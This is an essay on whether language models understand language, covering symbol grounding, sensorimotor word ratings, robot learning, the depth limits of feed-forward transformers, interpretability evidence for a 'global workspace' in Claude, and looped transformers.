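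Most words don't need sensory grounding of their own. Harnad's *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, cites a study of dictionaries which found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest. But those 1,000 must get their meaning in some other way, or the definitions would be circular. Harnad thinks they get it from the ability to recognise and handle the things the words stand for. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he accepts that ChatGPT does far more than one would expect of a system without this ability, and suggests that regularities in language, which emerge only in enormous quantities of text, help to make up for the lack.

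Coelho Mollo and Millière object that icons and categories are only more representations, which also need a connection to the world. Harnad can fairly answer that the ability to pick out apples involves apples themselves, not just a link between two states in the head. But this doesn't solve the frog's problem. Suppose a robot puts a wax apple in the fruit bowl. It has made a mistake if its category is apples, but not if its category is things that look like apples. If the robot's category is apples because someone corrected it during training, or because wax apples turned out badly for it, then what the category means depends largely on a history of learning, as it does in Coelho Mollo and Millière's own theory.

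It is also unclear how much ability Harnad requires. Someone paralysed from birth can learn what apples are by looking at them, so handling can't be essential for every word. Harnad says he doesn't know how many senses, or what kind of body, are necessary. A chatbot that takes images can recognise apples in photographs, and could presumably do the same for many of the thousand words. Yet Harnad would credit a machine with understanding only if it were an autonomous robot whose abilities matched a person's over a lifetime. That is a sensible standard for *evidence* of understanding, but the argument from the dictionary implies a much weaker requirement.

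### A recorded lifetime

In a 2023 version of "The Vector Grounding Problem", Coelho Mollo and Millière test the importance of sensory data with a thought experiment they call the *sensorigraph*. In it, engineers have recordings of everything that many people sensed, and every movement they made, over their whole lives. They train a model to predict how the recordings continue, just as engineers now train models to predict text. This model would have far richer data than any language model, and the question is whether its states would be about the world.

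Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the data alone would not make them so. The recordings reach the model as numbers, and training rewards it for predicting more numbers. We can therefore ask whether its states represent only patterns in the recordings, just as we can ask whether a language model's states represent only patterns in text. They make a similar point about CLIP, a real model that learned from pictures with captions. Its training made the vector for each picture more similar to the vector for its own caption and less similar to the vectors for other captions. CLIP links words to images, but they doubt that it refers to anything, because the only standard of success in its training was whether picture and caption matched.

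They also hold that sensory data are unnecessary, because fine-tuning a text-only model for accuracy can be enough to give its states content. Anyone who rejects that argument about fine-tuning will also reject this half of the conclusion.

Even if sensory data don't guarantee reference, they could make it easier to achieve. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes select for states that track the world. Their argument applies to recordings too, and it makes the sensorigraph model a much stronger candidate for having such states than a language model. If a cup passes behind a jug, it comes out on the other side, so a predictor with limited storage would do well to keep track of it while it is hidden. Physical laws connect one moment of sensation to the next more tightly than anything connects the sentences of a conversation. Images also share shapes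 with the things they depict, which words rarely do, although Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that "Veni, vidi, vici" lists the events in the order they happened.

The recordings do leave something out. They contain plenty of action, but none of it is the model's. Suppose that half of all cups are fragile. A firm grip breaks 80% of the fragile ones and a gentle grip breaks 10%, while sturdy cups survive both. People can feel which kind they are holding, and they use a firm grip only on sturdy cups. A model that learns from video can't feel the difference:

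| Grip | Cups broken in the videos | Cups broken if a robot grips every cup this way |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0% | 40% |
| Gentle | 10% | 5% |

The model would correctly predict what happens in the videos and infer that a firm grip is safer. A robot that acted on this inference would break eight times as many cups as one that always gripped gently.

The sensorigraph avoids this mistake because it also records touch, so the model could learn to distinguish the cups. But once the cups are distinguished, the data contain no case of anyone gripping a fragile one firmly, and the model has to guess what would happen from more or less similar cases. A child can find out by squeezing a fragile cup. Pezzulo and colleagues define a world model partly by this kind of knowledge, of how actions change the hidden state of things.

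A predictor's errors also don't change its next input. If it predicts that the hand will move left and the hand moves right, the recording continues as before, and the model makes its next prediction from what actually happened. A robot that copies what people do has to continue from wherever its last error left it. If each step has a 1% chance of putting the robot in a situation unlike any in the recordings, its chance of avoiding this for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The recordings may not show how to recover from the robot's mistakes, even though they show people recovering from their own.

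All this limits what the model would know about cups and how well it could handle them, but its states could still be about cups. Someone who has watched a lot of cookery on television but never cooked has some false beliefs about soufflés, and those beliefs are still about soufflés. To conclude that the model's states would not be about cups, one has to hold, as Bickhard does, that content itself comes from anticipating the results of one's own actions.

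### How much a flower involves the torso

Whether models have the concepts people have is easier to investigate. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings that people and models gave to about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words on seven features not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including internal sensation, and through actions of five parts of the body. For example, they might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or with their torso.

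The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, which were also trained on images. Each rated the words four times. For features that don't refer to a particular sense or to movement, the models' average ratings mostly followed people's closely. GPT-4's rank correlation with the human averages, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.91 for ease of imagining, but only 0.64 for excitement. Correlations for the senses and movement were generally lower, but GPT-4 still reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions.

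People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual raters. They counted the features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less well than another person would:

| Model | Trained on images | Features naming no sense (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
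| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern is clear, but its details vary with the method. When Xu and colleagues compared the overall arrangement of words in each domain, the OpenAI models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features, and about 0.21 lower for movement features, than for features that involve neither. The Google models' agreement dropped by about 0.24 for sensory features and by no more than that for movement features.

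To test whether images helped, Xu and colleagues first measured how strongly each feature correlates with vision in the human ratings. Ease of imagining correlates strongly, and taste hardly at all. GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on the more visual features, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26%. Xu and colleagues call this a pilot analysis because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images and OpenAI has not published the details.

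Other numbers in the same paper make the explanation less convincing. One measure is how much less a model agrees with individual people than they agree with each other, in standard deviations. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, this gap fell from 1.44 to −0.47 for vision, so GPT-4 agreed with people better than they did with each other. But the gap for taste fell even further, from 2.79 to 0.05, even though pictures have no flavour. Gemini, which was trained on images, had a gap of 1.79 for vision, which is worse than that of GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images may well have helped, but some of the apparent effect of seeing could be due to a better model.

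The ratings also measure knowledge *about* experience. When the researchers asked how much the models experienced things by sensing or moving, the replies were that the models had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings do. The woman with no sense of smell could give "rose" a high rating for smell because she knows what other people say about roses. A model that gets the torso wrong is missing a fact about people, but it could still refer to flowers perfectly well.

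Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why movement is the hardest part. People may seldom write down which parts of the body they use, since everybody knows, or knowing about movement may depend on having a body to move. They support the second explanation by citing evidence that damage to the brain's motor areas makes it harder to process action words. But that evidence comes from people who learned the words with a body. If the first explanation is right, a model should improve after reading enough descriptions of how people move, which could be tested.

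### Colour without sight

People who have been blind from birth are a natural comparison, because they depend on what others tell them about colour. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts, and responded to them, much as sighted people do. The gap in their experience covers every colour, rather than the single shade missing in Hume's example, but language can evidently fill a good deal of it. Someone who has never seen anything can learn that lemons and canaries have the same colour, and that orange is closer to red than to green. Text-only models also pick up these relations, at least roughly.

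A sighted person knows something about yellow that a blind woman has not learned from any description. Their concepts of yellow differ, but both refer to the same colour. If she says that lemons are blue, she has said something false about their colour, and she would want to be corrected.

Harnad thinks the example of blind people does not help defenders of language models. In his view, a blind person understands talk of colour because she has grounded enough other words through touch, hearing and the rest of her experience. He says the same of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood. Xu and colleagues also warn that what we learn by touch overlaps with what we learn by sight. Studies of blindness therefore cannot show what a learner with no senses at all would understand.

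A blind person can't perceive yellow by touch or hearing, so their word "yellow" has to be connected to the colour through what other people see and say. Harnad agrees and calls this indirect grounding, which narrows the dispute to whether *every* word could be grounded this way. He thinks not, because definitions would then lead only to other definitions. But people who had seen and eaten apples wrote about them in a language model's training text, so a chain runs from the model's state through their sentences to apples. Harnad's answer is that those sentences were grounded for the people who wrote them and mean nothing *to* the model. He may be right, but that is a claim about what the model understands, and a state can be about apples in a system that understands nothing, as the edge detectors in the visual cortex are about edges.

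### Robots that learn words and movements together

If the sensorigraph's defect is that its actions belong to someone else, engineers could give the model a body. How much this would change depends on how they do it.

In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks a spoken request into simple steps that a robot can carry out, and separate software controls the camera and the arm. The language model gets no further training on what happens, so if the robot drops a cup, the model's weights stay the same, and so does whatever its state for "cup" represented. Coelho Mollo and Millière have this arrangement in mind when they say that connecting a language model to a robot adds nothing to the model's ability to refer.

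*Vision-language-action models* are trained to turn a camera image and an instruction into a movement. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from text, or from text and images. Coelho Mollo and Millière name Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence as recent examples. Their training data combine images, language, data from the robot's joints, sequences of movements and task descriptions. In these models, the states that respond to "cup" help steer a gripper, and training can change them if they steer it badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training keeps at least some of these states because they contribute to movements with the intended result.

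That is true of a robot that practises and learns from its own successes. It is less obviously true of one that learns from demonstrations. In the simplest form of such training, someone guides a robot through a task, and the model then learns to give a high probability to each recorded movement *a*, given the instruction *w* and what the robot had sensed so far, *o*:

$$L = -\log p(a \mid w, o)$$

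This is the same loss as in pretraining, with movements in place of words. If the person picked up the cup by the handle, the model is penalised for choosing the rim, even if the rim would have worked. The trainers presumably discard failed demonstrations, so success affects training only through their choice of examples, much as truth affects it through the judgement of raters. For this reason, Pezzulo and colleagues describe the training of these models as mostly passive. The robot may act for itself in a later stage, which is typically much shorter. Such a model can therefore spend most of its training in the sensorigraph's position and only a little in that of the child with the cup.

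Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument doesn't establish whether any of this improves a model's grasp of *words*, since it is about how the training works and includes no tests. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A robot that slows down for "fragile" might have learned to do so only for cups. If it also slowed down for a light bulb it had never handled, but not for a tennis ball, it would have connected the word with a way of handling things in general. In July 2026 Pezzulo and colleagues still counted flexible generalisation to new tasks among the significant challenges for such robots.

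Xu and colleagues' ratings could be used in a more direct test that avoids the confusion of comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Researchers could train one copy of a language model on robot movements and another on the same amount of extra text, then ask both to rate how strongly words relate to the hand, the arm and the torso. If only the first copy's ratings moved closer to people's, it would have learned something from the movements that more text did not provide. Its ratings might also get less like people's, because further training can overwrite what a network has already learned.

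## Whether a feed-forward design rules out understanding

Adding a camera or a robot arm to a model changes its inputs and outputs, but not how it computes one from the other. A transformer still computes each output in a single feed-forward pass, and some people think this alone rules out understanding. Someone listening to a story keeps a picture of the situation in mind, revises it as they listen, and uses it to interpret the next sentence. They argue that a language model instead computes one prediction and then starts again on a text that is one token longer, so it has no evolving state of mind and cannot understand.

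The model carries over more from one word to the next than the objection implies. Attention lets it use its activations from earlier positions in the text, and the software normally stores these to avoid recomputing them. But stored activations never change, and each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. If a deep layer works out at one word that a character is lying, the shallow layers can't use that conclusion at the next word.

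### Where a loop could be

Something like feedback might still occur in three places. First, each layer refines the result of the layer below, much as a brain might refine an idea over several rounds of feedback. The layers don't form a loop, but they can serve the same purpose for a limited number of steps. Second, the model takes the text it has generated so far as input when it generates more. Third, it can write out its reasoning or keep notes in a file, and use these intermediate results later. The second and third are actual loops, since output returns as input.

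Suppose a recurrent network has to keep track of whether a lamp is on. Its state after the *t*-th input depends on its previous state and the new input:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The lamp is off at first. The input is 1 when someone presses the switch and 0 when nobody does, and *f* flips the state after each 1. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the lamp is on, on, off and on. The network can compute these states with one small circuit that it uses four times.

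Now build four copies of the circuit, stack them, and connect the output of each copy to the one above. Give the first input to the bottom copy, the second input to the next, and so on. This network has no feedback, and it computes

$$s_4 = f(f(f(f(s_0, x_1), x_2), x_3), x_4)$$

which is exactly what the recurrent network computes. Engineers call this *unrolling*, and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps. A feed-forward network can even do more in the same number of steps, because its layers don't have to be copies of each other.

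This matters for any theory that identifies a mental state by its functional role, meaning its causes and effects. Each state of the recurrent network has a counterpart in the unrolled one, with the same immediate causes and effects. On such a theory, if neither network ever runs for more than four steps, either both have a belief about the lamp or neither does. Block's lookup table can still lack the belief even if both networks have it, because the table gives the right answers without going through the steps.

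The two networks stop matching at the fifth press, when the recurrent network flips its state again but the unrolled one has no layers left. A functional role includes what a state *would* do, so a state that can change any number of times has a different role from one that can change only four times. On these theories, finite depth limits which mental states a network can have, but it doesn't rule out mental states altogether. People have limits of this kind too, since anyone would eventually lose count of the presses.

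### Running out of layers

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) argues that language models meet this problem whenever they have to keep track of a changing situation. A transformer updates its picture of the situation by combining the old picture with the new input. The result must sit in a higher layer than the old picture, because each layer can use only the output of lower layers. Each update therefore moves the picture up the stack until it reaches the top. If each update takes one layer, GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, could follow the lamp through twelve inputs.

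In practice a transformer can do much better, because it can process the whole sequence at once instead of in order. The lamp's final state depends only on whether the number of presses is odd. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The first layer can work out whether each neighbouring pair contains an odd number of presses, writing 1 for odd and 0 for even, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The second layer does the same to those results and gets 1, 1. The third gets 0, so the lamp is off. Eight inputs took three layers, and in general *n* inputs take about log₂ *n*, so forty layers would be enough for about a trillion inputs.

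Mozer and colleagues cite two proofs of this kind. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that about log *n* layers are enough to recognise strings of length *n* in a regular language (a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check). The same depth is enough to work out which points are connected in a network of *n* points. Fagnou and colleagues proved that a transformer needs log *n* + 1 layers to follow an entity through *n* changes, and their experimental results were consistent with the proof.

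These results make the depth limit much less severe for some tasks. But Mozer and colleagues point out that Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The shortcut also works only when a series of updates can be combined into something simpler, as two presses of a switch cancel out. A remark's effect on a friendship may depend on everything that has passed between the two people, and it may be impossible to work out the joint effect of two remarks without knowing how things stood before the first. A model that follows such a story may have to process the remarks in order, using one or more layers for each. It can still follow separate friendships in parallel, so a quarrel in one doesn't increase the number of layers needed for the other.

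### A hidden number and a fishing trip

Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two failures. In the first, a user asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say only whether it was higher or lower than each guess. The model said that its number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. A player can answer consistently without choosing a number, but only by keeping track of which numbers are still possible. In the second, Gemini 3 Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, chose 42 and correctly said it was lower than 60, but when the user then guessed 42, it said "lower" again.

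Neither conversation is good evidence that a model had too few layers. After two guesses, the model only had to notice that a number below 41 can't be above 70, which takes very little depth. Gemini 3 Thinking had already written down 42, and according to Mozer and colleagues the number was still part of its input, so it failed to use information it had. A person who did this would seem not to be paying attention or not to have understood the game, but it isn't obvious that a feedback connection would have helped.

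The second failure fits the explanation better. A user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off work, got out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, then asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals. The model gave advice for a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank. The model answered that this was highly likely, switching to the financial meaning of "bank" without acknowledging the change.

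Lepori and colleagues studied errors like this in Gemma2-9B. In the shallow layers, the vector for "bank" mixed the two meanings, and only deeper layers clearly represented the river meaning. If the model resolves the meaning at the sixth layer, for example, the first five layers can't use the result when they process the rest of the conversation. When the cash machine comes up, those layers may therefore link it with the financial kind of bank. Mozer and colleagues say that newer and more powerful models make this mistake much less often, though they think the weakness in the design remains.

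The model had worked out the right meaning, but in a place where some of its later processing couldn't use it. Beckmann and Queloz found something similar in models whose circuit for valid reasoning is overridden by cruder mechanisms. We can reasonably call such understanding unreliable. If a reader mistook Fred's river bank for a financial institution halfway down the page, we would say they had lost track of the meaning, but we wouldn't conclude that they had never understood the first sentence.

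### Thinking on paper

A model can avoid the problem by writing "Fred is at the river". Those words then enter the network at the first layer, so every layer can use them. Mozer and colleagues accept that written reasoning lets a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't, and they think this is why the leading models have come to rely on it. But they call it a "cop out" for the small inferences that people make without noticing. They say it is normal to talk yourself through a calculus problem but a bit odd to keep reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related. Writing also takes extra computation and uses up space in the context window.

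The loop through written text also carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, while the model's vector at each layer consists of thousands of numbers. Later positions can still use that vector through attention, but only in higher layers. Information from the top of the network can return to the bottom only through the token.

These are good reasons to want a better design, but they mostly concern efficiency. Someone who can multiply large numbers only on paper still understands multiplication. The more a system relies on notes, though, the more natural it is to attribute the understanding to the model and its notes together. An example is the models that solved ARC-AGI-3's games only when the software preserved their earlier reasoning.

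### What a single pass can hold

A single pass holds more than the objection suggests. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of internal states that it can report, hold in mind and reason with, and that it does much more processing without using them. They compare this set to the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists find in the brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel and outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace where many of them can access it.

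Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds the states that would make the model more likely to say a given word. They took the vector at some layer and calculated how a tiny change to it would alter the last layer's vector, both at the same position and at later ones. They then averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

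Here *h* with subscripts *ℓ* and *t* is the vector at layer *ℓ* and position *t*. Multiplying any vector from that layer by this matrix, then converting the result to word scores in the usual way, gives a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say at some point. The averaging is essential because a vector's effect in a single text depends on the context. A vector representing spiders makes "eight" more likely in a question about legs, but over a thousand varied texts it should mostly favour "spider".

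Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in this scheme, and about 25 of them are typically active at once. The researchers call the states made up of a few such directions the *J-space*. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The contents of the J-space change from layer to layer in ways that look like steps of thought. When Claude Opus 4.5 received "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the network, followed by 42 and then the answer, 49. The model did not write down 21 or 42. Claude held these results in successive layers of a single pass, whereas a recurrent network might hold each one in turn in the same place.

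Gurnee and colleagues tested what these states do by swapping them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a question about the passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. They repeated this with eight passages and found much the same pattern.

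The model must therefore have used information about the language in at least two ways. Some of its processing used the state for "Spanish" to answer whatever question came up, and some produced Spanish without using that state. The first is relevant to understanding because people who understand a fact can put it to new uses. A parrot that had learned to continue Spanish sentences would have only the ability to produce Spanish.

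The swaps don't always work. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how a single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, which also covered months, animals and numbers, such swaps put the intended answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Some of the failures may be due to the method, because the lens can detect only concepts that have a single token of their own.

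Removing the J-space also had selective effects. When the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at each position, the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it scored lower on questions that require two steps of reasoning. Its score fell almost to zero when they removed the directions over the widest range of layers. Without these directions, the model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced the J-space's role. If so, written reasoning and the stack of layers are partly interchangeable, as one would expect if both function as a loop.

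All this takes place in a feed-forward network. Gurnee and colleagues say that the information sharing they observed happens within one pass, whereas the brain's workspace depends on recurrent connections, which a transformer lacks. They don't know whether this difference affects what the workspace can do. Neither the swaps nor the interventions on Othello-GPT can settle whether a state is about the world or only about text.

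### What the commentators made of it

Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to respond. He was persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results within a single pass, and he replicated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He had expected something like this, since a network that computes (3 + 4) × 2 has to store the 7 somewhere. One result counts against a simpler explanation he considered, that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, so swapping one partly swaps the other. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. He offered no strong opinion on whether the memory resembles the brain's workspace.

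Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, found a resemblance between language models and the brain. But in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they call the models' lack of self-sustaining recurrent activity a key difference. In the brain, loops between regions keep a thought going. The brain also stays active when nothing is happening around it, whereas a transformer does nothing until it receives input. Sleep and anaesthesia disrupt the brain's self-sustaining activity in characteristic ways.

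They think two facts may partly make up for this. The J-space extends over many layers, which can carry out steps one after another, as in the arithmetic example. The model also generates one token after another, and for as long as it continues, each state can influence later ones. When researchers ask a model to talk to itself about nothing in particular, it produces a stream of words that Dehaene and Naccache compare to a wandering mind. Removing the J-space disrupts this stream.

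Dehaene and Naccache's theory also predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly. In the brain, this happens through a burst of self-amplifying activity called *ignition*, and a faint stimulus either gets in or doesn't. They first wrote that the Anthropic team had not shown anything like this, and the team then ran more tests. The researchers completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In early layers, the model's response varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the response was close to that for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This all-or-nothing response therefore doesn't require feedback, even if feedback produces it in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache still regard ignition as not fully demonstrated.

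Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious about the workspace. They find strong evidence for a *set* of states that the model can report and reason with. They see signs that these states form a unified *stream*, in which all of them share the same mechanisms and current states influence later ones, but they aren't convinced. In principle, some states could be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, with little connection between the two groups. The objection about states of mind depends partly on whether the states are unified, because someone who follows a story has one picture of the situation and not just a collection of useful facts. The arithmetic example does show earlier contents shaping later ones, but only within a narrow task.

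### Models that repeat their layers

If the missing loops were what kept transformers from having a workspace, adding some should make a clear difference. *Looped transformers* apply the same layers several times before they produce a token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write each repetition as

$$h_{r+1} = F(h_r)$$

where *F* is the repeated block of layers and *h* is the vector that it refines. They describe a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues between an ordinary model with 24 layers and a looped one that used 12 layers twice, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, 34.3 against 29.3, but was slightly worse at predicting text. Repetition seems to help with some kinds of reasoning, although a model with half as many distinct layers has less room to store what it has learned.

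In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the Anthropic team's tests to two looped models in September. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn repeats a block of four layers, sixteen times in this study. For comparison, they also tested Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. In all three models, they used the lens to find states they could change to alter the model's answers, so a workspace of this kind can form whether or not a model repeats its layers.

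The looped models maintained intermediate results in different ways. When Ouro was given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, its states in the first loop represented boots and shoes. "Italy" appeared in the second loop, and the model worked it out again in each later loop instead of passing the state along. When Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another during only the second loop, the answer changed as intended in 21% of trials, because later loops tended to restore the original concept. Continuing the swap in every remaining loop raised this to 38%, close to Qwen's 42%.

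Huginn seemed to do what the objection requires, but it was recomputing its answer at every step and had no lasting memory of it. When asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, it had a state for "Tokyo" by the second or third repetition, and the state was still there at the sixteenth. However, Huginn receives its original input again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid cut off this input halfway through, the answer fell from about 11th place in the lens's list of words to 2,749th within one repetition, and soon to no better than chance. When they substituted the input from another prompt, even as late as the twelfth repetition, the model switched to that prompt's answer.

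Loops also made no consistent difference to whether a model could name a concept that researchers had artificially added to its activations. Gurnee and colleagues had found that Claude often could. In Wang and Reid's tests, Ouro put the added concept first 31% of the time, while Huginn and the ordinary Qwen model failed. Wang and Reid connect Ouro's success with its training, which required it to predict the next token at the end of every loop. They tested only one model of each type, and the three differ in size and training as well as design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

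These models also lack the kind of recurrence that Mozer and colleagues want. Repeating the layers makes the network deeper, but the model still processes all the words of a text in parallel. Each update therefore moves its picture of the situation further up the stack of layers, until no repetitions remain. To keep updating the picture indefinitely, the model would have to feed a deep layer's result at one word into the shallow layers at the next. Developers have avoided this because it makes training slow. A transformer can learn from every position in a document at once, whereas a fully recurrent model has to finish with one word before it can start on the next. Mozer and colleagues suggest doing most of the training in parallel and adding these connections late in the process.

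### Understanding without feedback, and experience without it

The objection to understanding is strongest when a situation changes many times in ways that no shortcut can summarise, and the model has nowhere to write anything down. A transformer may then lose track of the situation, in which case it doesn't understand it. How much a model can follow at once depends on its depth, its training and the notes it makes. This limit is no reason to deny that a model can understand a short story, a sum or a sentence about a river bank, because a recurrent system could process any of these in a few steps, and a feed-forward system could copy those steps.

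The missing feedback could matter in itself for consciousness. According to *recurrent processing theory*, a single sweep of activity through the brain's sensory areas is unconscious, however far it gets, and a perception becomes conscious only when later areas feed back to earlier ones. On this theory, an unrolled copy of a conscious system would not be conscious, even if it went through the same steps and gave the same answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that conscious perception may take longer than one sweep only because it needs more processing steps, which extra layers could supply. A defender of recurrent processing theory can reply that this is a different theory. The experiments on Claude can't decide between the two because they measure what information does in the model.

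Whether they measure consciousness depends on what consciousness is. Butlin and colleagues distinguish *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, from *phenomenal consciousness*, or felt experience. They take the J-space as evidence of access consciousness to the extent that it is a workspace, but remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect that once we understand access in enough detail, nothing about experience will be left to explain. Anthropic says the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

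Someone can therefore think that a language model understands a good deal but has no experiences, and the lack of feedback would support the second view without counting against the first. Philosophers who hold that all aboutness comes from experience can argue instead that a system without feedback has no experience and so has no states about anything. But that argument depends on recurrent processing theory as well as their own theory of meaning, and unrolling gives anyone who defines mental states by their functional role a reason to reject recurrent processing theory.
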